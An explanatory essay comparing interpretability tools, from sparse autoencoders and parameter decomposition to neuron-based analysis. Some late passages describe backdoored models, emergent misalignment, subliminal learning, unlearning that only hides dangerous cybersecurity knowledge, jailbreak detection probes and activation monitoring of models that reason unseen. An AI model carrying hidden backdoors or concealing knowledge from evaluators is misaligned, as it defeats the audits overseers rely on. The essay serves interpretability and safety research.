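A sparse autoencoder turns a layer's activations, x, into a longer list of feature activations, f, and then uses f to rebuild x. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe the two steps like this:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

rebuilt x = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The autoencoder learns the weights W_e, the constants b_d and b_e, and the directions d. Each direction has a length of 1 and stands for one feature. Training minimises

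loss = Σ(x − rebuilt x)² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most features to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Texts about tennis set their activations to (5, 0), texts about volcanoes to (3, 4) and texts about tax law to (0, 5). The first neuron fires for both tennis and volcanoes, so it looks polysemantic. An autoencoder could read three features from the two activations, x₁ and x₂:

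tennis = ReLU(x₁ − ¾x₂)

volcanoes = ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 12.5)

tax = ReLU(x₂ − 4/3 x₁)

Their directions are (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1).

| Text | Neurons | Tennis feature | Volcano feature | Tax feature | Rebuilt neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (5, 0) |
| Volcanoes | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 0 | (3, 4) |
| Tax law | (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (0, 5) |

The sparsity penalty favours the separate volcano feature. The autoencoder could also rebuild (3, 4) from 3 units of tennis and 4 of tax, but these add up to 7, while the volcano feature needs only 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for tennis and tax and 0.5 for volcano.

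The same autoencoder fails on a text that mentions volcanoes at half strength and sets the neurons to (1.5, 2). All three features stay at zero, so the autoencoder reconstructs nothing. Different weights would not help, because (1.5, 2) lies inside the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5), and a weighted sum with a threshold can't be positive inside a triangle without being positive at one of its corners. A volcano feature that caught the weak mention would therefore also fire for tennis, tax, or when both neurons were at zero.

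A method that searched for the sparsest way to produce (1.5, 2) would find 2.5 units of the volcano feature. Bricken and colleagues avoided such methods partly because they might recover features that the model cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so it should have similar limits.

### From 512 neurons to 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons on 100 billion tokens. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activation vectors. The autoencoders ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the researchers studied one with 4,096 most closely.

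This is the model whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The median feature scored 12.

This was a strong result for features, but the model was an extreme case. It had only one layer of 512 neurons to handle several languages, computer code and web traffic, so features probably had to share neurons. Its neurons were also ungated. The scores are therefore weak evidence about neurons in a model with dozens of layers and thousands of neurons per layer.

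A high score also doesn't show that the features capture everything the layer does. Bricken and colleagues list this coverage as a requirement separate from being able to interpret when a feature fires and what it changes later in the network.

### The missing curve detectors

Curve detectors are probably the best-studied neurons in InceptionV1, but researchers had found none for curves at certain angles. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers and found features for several of the missing angles. To avoid judging features by their strongest examples alone, Gorton divided each feature's activation range into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each.

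Some neurons that had no type in the 2020 classification split into recognisable parts. One seemed to mix brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and more complicated patterns, and the autoencoder gave these separate features. Another neuron, which detected boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

Another possible explanation for the missing detectors is that the network represents angle as a continuous quantity, and the autoencoder divides that range into as many features as its size allows. If one neuron responds most to curves at 20 degrees and another to curves at 40, a curve at 30 degrees will activate both. An autoencoder with enough features can give this combination its own feature, and a larger one could add features for 25 and 35 degrees.

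The sparsity penalty also affects which features an autoencoder finds. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles, which Gorton thought was probably a case of superposition. The autoencoder mostly split it into two single-curve features but also kept a double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger. This fits Gorton's earlier suspicion that the double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. But a researcher who had used only the lower penalty would have reported a double-curve feature as part of the network.

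According to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly returned copies of existing neurons. We would expect this where each neuron already represents one feature, but Gorton's results suggest that not every neuron in the original InceptionV1 does.

### Mixed and incomplete features

Learned features also have problems. One is feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder learns several narrower features in place of a single broad one, such as a feature for each breed of dog instead of one for dogs. No size is obviously correct, so the number of features depends on the size the researcher chooses as well as on the model.

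Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption*, which studied features for the first letter of a word. A feature may appear to fire on every word beginning with S but not fire on one particular word, because a feature for that word encodes the first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages the autoencoder to merge features that occur together. Suppose "begins with S" and "the word 'short'" are directions at right angles, and the model represents both with a strength of 1 when it reads "short". Two separate features would have a total activation of 2, while a single feature pointing halfway between them would need an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the autoencoder uses the merged feature and leaves the S feature off. A researcher tracing a circuit would then wrongly conclude that the model had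 not represented the first letter.

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether features separate the meanings of a word, repeating a test they had run on neurons. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of the GPT-2 features active on words with several meanings responded about equally to two of those meanings. An autoencoder with four times as many features gave almost the same percentages, so a shortage of features doesn't seem to be the cause. In Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%.

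As with neurons, these features may just detect a word, which is a problem only when someone labels a "bank" feature "finance". That explanation is harder to defend for the most striking example, a GPT-2 feature that fired at similar strengths for both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label described adjectives and adverbs for sound or scale. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but a feature that fires for so many words can't identify any one of them. It may track something much more general, or nothing a short label could describe.

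Features with similar labels can also have different effects. Work published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in May 2026 examined the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" and found three features that all seemed to concern blue, judging by the tokens they promoted. The features differed on closer inspection, and the top examples for one were not specific to blue. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the model's answer when they reversed its activation.

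Steering a feature can also change behaviour that its label doesn't cover. When Anthropic researchers adjusted features that seemed to concern gender bias, they sometimes changed age bias too. Steering another feature, which they associated with neutrality, reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little apparent harm to the model's abilities.

Some comparisons favour learned features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni and colleagues compared how well autoencoder features and a model's own units separated labelled concepts, measuring the distance between each feature's or unit's activations for one concept and for another. The features separated concepts better, although making them sparser did not always help. This supports the claim that autoencoders reduce mixing, but doesn't show that they remove it. A feature can also separate the concepts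 in a test while missing others through absorption.

### What an autoencoder leaves out

An autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activations perfectly, and any circuit built from its features leaves out whatever it misses. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing circuits requires autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

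The usual way of reporting the error can hide this. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, deleting the layer's output raises it to 7.0, and using the autoencoder's version raises it to 2.1. The autoencoder has recovered 4.9 of the 5.0 points, or 98%. But late in training, a model may need much more compute to lower its loss by 0.1. Bushnaq notes that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. In a reply, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but said it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute.

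Neurons don't have this reconstruction error, because they are the parts the model uses. An error appears only when a researcher leaves some out, as Tigges and colleagues did with weak activations.

### Features against simpler tools

An imperfect list of features could still be useful if it helped people detect or control what a model does. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training simple classifiers, called probes, to detect harmful requests. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and the team tested the probes on jailbreaks that were not in the probes' training data. They expected a probe that used only a few autoencoder features to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns than one that used the raw activations.

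Instead, probes on raw activations were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks, and probes on autoencoder features did worse. The autoencoders may have failed to find the right features. Or the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case a short list of features would be a poor way to detect it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features had an advantage in four situations where ordinary probes might struggle: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The features sometimes won on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing among them all did not give consistently better results than using the ordinary methods alone. Comparing the whole sets is a fair test because any additional method will win on a few datasets by chance.

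Other researchers found narrower advantages for features. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends feature-based probes over raw-activation probes when compute is limited at the time of use. In earlier work on detecting prompts about biological weapons, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers also found that features worked better in a few situations, but they called raw activations a strong baseline and warned that features added a lot of complexity.

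Hardly any of these tests compared features with neurons. In a 2024 study that did, Chaudhary and Geiger tried to separate different kinds of geographic knowledge in GPT-2 and found that autoencoder features did worse than the network's own neurons.

Poor results on detection weaken the case for building safety tools on features, but features may still be useful for exploring a model, since a probe can detect harmful requests without showing how the model recognises them. Anthropic's interpretability team, which published much of the early work on features, has also shifted its main focus away from decomposing models fully into interpretable parts and towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so there is more need to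 monitor their activations.

### Splitting the weights

Sparse autoencoders split a network's activations into parts. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights, because they determine how the network computes those activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three goals: the parts should add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

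The parts are usually rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For example:

[2 1; 1 2] = 1.5 × [1 1; 1 1] + 0.5 × [1 −1; −1 1]

Here a semicolon separates the rows. The first part depends on the sum of the two inputs and the second on their difference. If the inputs are (3, 3), the difference is zero, so a researcher could delete the second part without changing the output, (9, 9). If the inputs are (3, −3), the sum is zero, so only the second part is needed. Someone who split the matrix by column would need both columns in both cases.

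A layer's neurons already provide one such decomposition. The matrix that turns activations into the layer's output has one column per neuron, which is that neuron's output vector, and each column forms a rank-one part that depends on a single activation. If every neuron were a separate mechanism, parameter decomposition could recover the individual neurons. It can also combine several neurons or split one, so unlike a taxonomy of neurons, it doesn't assume that neurons are the right units.

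In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied VPD, Goodfire's version of parameter decomposition, to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A second network estimates the causal importance of each part of the weights on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down so that few parts count as important, while checking that the model still works without the unimportant ones. An extra part for each matrix holds whatever the learned parts leave out, so the parts always add up to the original weights.

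The check is strict. VPD must be able to remove the unimportant parts in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. To see why this matters, suppose a single set of weights, W, handles all dogs, and a decomposition replaces it with a poodle part, a spaniel part and a correction:

W = W + W − W

On a photograph of a poodle, someone could keep the poodle part, delete the spaniel part and the correction, and get the right answer. The decomposition would look sparse and specialised, though the network doesn't distinguish poodles from spaniels. But if only the correction is deleted, the poodle and spaniel parts add up to 2W, which is wrong. Testing every combination of parts would expose this error and should prevent the feature splitting that autoencoders allow.

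Nobody can test every combination, so the earlier method tried them at random, while VPD searches for the combinations that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found less splitting with VPD than with transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features. VPD's parts were about as interpretable as transcoder features. They also gave a better balance between using few parts and preserving the model's output, at least under standard training objectives. To test their understanding, the researchers rewrote some weights by hand to change how the model predicts emoticons.

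VPD found fewer live parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, which Linsefors counts as evidence against superposition there. The parts and neurons therefore can't match one to one. Either some parts combine several neurons, or some neurons do nothing important by the method's measure. The model is small, and nobody knows whether a model a thousand times larger would give the same result.

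VPD has an advantage over both neurons and autoencoders for attention layers, where it found parts that span several attention heads. Neuron-based methods are of little use there because attention layers don't have neurons in the sense that MLP layers do.

### Training cleaner networks

Researchers have also tried to avoid mixed neurons by changing the network. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual nonlinearity with

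SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax function turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest values. Here are the results for three hypothetical neurons.

| Readings | Activations |
|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | (2.73, 0, 0) |
| (3, 3, 0) | (1.46, 1.46, 0) |
| (3, 1, 0) | (2.53, 0.11, 0) |

In a network that uses the softmax linear unit (SoLU) activation function, a neuron produces a larger output when it fires alone, and strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. This discourages the network from spreading a feature over several neurons. The share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from about 35% to about 60% with this change.

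The change alone made the models' predictions worse, so the researchers added a normalisation step after the new nonlinearity, which restored most of the lost performance. This step also created a way around the restriction, because it enlarges a list of small activations, so features spread thinly over many neurons can become large enough to use again. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some neurons had become clearer while other features had moved into these small activations, where they were hard to see.

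Bricken and colleagues later tried a much stronger restriction, allowing only one neuron to fire at a time. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why using the example of a network with one neuron, which is either on or off. The text contains four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token.

| The neuron fires for | Average loss |
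|---|---|
| A | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly there, but three tokens remain possible everywhere else. If it fires for A and B, two tokens are possible in every case. The mixed neuron gives the lower loss, although nothing is in superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce fully monosemantic language models.

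If A and B in their example led to the same next token, the loss would fall to ½ × ln 2, or about 0.35. A network short of neurons therefore achieves the lowest loss by grouping contexts with similar continuations, as the "John" neuron does for password crackers and Gospels. The resulting mixtures need not be arbitrary, and could look a lot like the related offshoots Cammarata describes.

OpenAI tried restricting the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models on Python code with almost all their weights forced to zero, so each neuron could connect to only a few other units. For simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

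One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the quoted text, where the model predicts the closing mark. A person can follow the whole process without a second network to interpret it.

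These models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models with the same abilities, so they are unlikely to replace commercial models. Some of their units also still represent more than one concept. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is more encouraging, though it is an image classifier and not a language model.

### Using neurons without training anything

In the second of their November 2026 studies, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons directly with trained tools. For each task, either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and the tokens that the J-lens associates with their output vectors.

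These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. Trained probes also did better in Google DeepMind's detection results. Neurons are most attractive when nobody has labelled examples, such as when a new kind of misuse appears. Someone has to describe the neurons first, but researchers can reuse the descriptions for any number of tasks.

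Retraining keeps every neuron in its place, so in their audits of retrained models, the researchers could easily compare each neuron with its original version. Besides the models with backdoors, they audited some that showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The researchers traced the behaviours to particular neurons and built methods that could find them from the weights.

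They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, using mechanisms similar to a backdoor. Suppose retraining changes a few neurons so that they fire on questions about hacking and push the model away from the right answer. The model would fail a test of dangerous knowledge, just as it would if the knowledge were gone, but anyone who switched those neurons off could get the answers back.

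Neurons suit these uses even if many of them are polysemantic. An auditor who wants to know what changed between two models needs neurons that stay comparable more than neurons that each have a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each model could produce different lists of features, which the auditor would first have to match up.

### One direction with four effects

Neurons, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors all rely on directions in a model's activations. Researchers commonly assume that adding a direction to the activations adds a concept, and that adding more of it makes the concept stronger. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges both assumptions.

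In one experiment, Hewitt trained a single steering vector, v, and four multipliers for it. Each multiplier made the model perform a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, without performing the other three. So a larger multiple of v did not produce a stronger version of the same concept. In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards a third task unrelated to either.

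Nonlinearities allow the same direction to have different effects at different strengths. Suppose two later neurons, one promoting negative sentiment and the other promoting French, both take as input the strength, s, of the same direction. The sentiment neuron outputs ReLU(s − 1). The French neuron outputs ReLU(s − 4) and reduces negative sentiment by twice its activation.

| Strength of the direction | Push towards negative sentiment | Push towards French |
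|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 − 8 = −1 | 4 |

A researcher would label this direction "negative sentiment" after testing it only at strength 3, but "French" after testing it only at strength 8.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial. Training can adjust every number in a vector, and in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions this freedom may lead it to unusual directions that never appear when the model reads ordinary text. Hewitt replies that vectors from sparse autoencoders, or from averages of activations, are no more natural, and that vectors trained directly often steer better. The objection therefore needs a precise definition of "natural" that excludes Hewitt's vectors. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, and that probes and steering often work well.

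The experiments show what a model can do with a direction, but not how often it does so in normal use. They are still a problem for any description that gives a direction one meaning at every strength. A sparse autoencoder builds both assumptions into its formula, which multiplies each feature's direction by its activation and adds the results. The problem is smaller for parameter decomposition, which tests its parts by removing them and running the model, but a label for one of those parts could still be wrong at an unusual strength.

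Neurons have an advantage here because their activations show which strengths occur in practice. If a neuron's activation ranges from −1 to 9 on ordinary text, researchers can add its output vector at several strengths in that range and see whether the effect grows steadily or becomes a different effect. They could repeat the test with pairs of neurons that often fire together, to see whether the combined effect is close to the sum of the separate effects. Hewitt's result would be a serious problem for neuron descriptions if the effects often changed within these normal ranges, but a much smaller one if they changed only far outside them.
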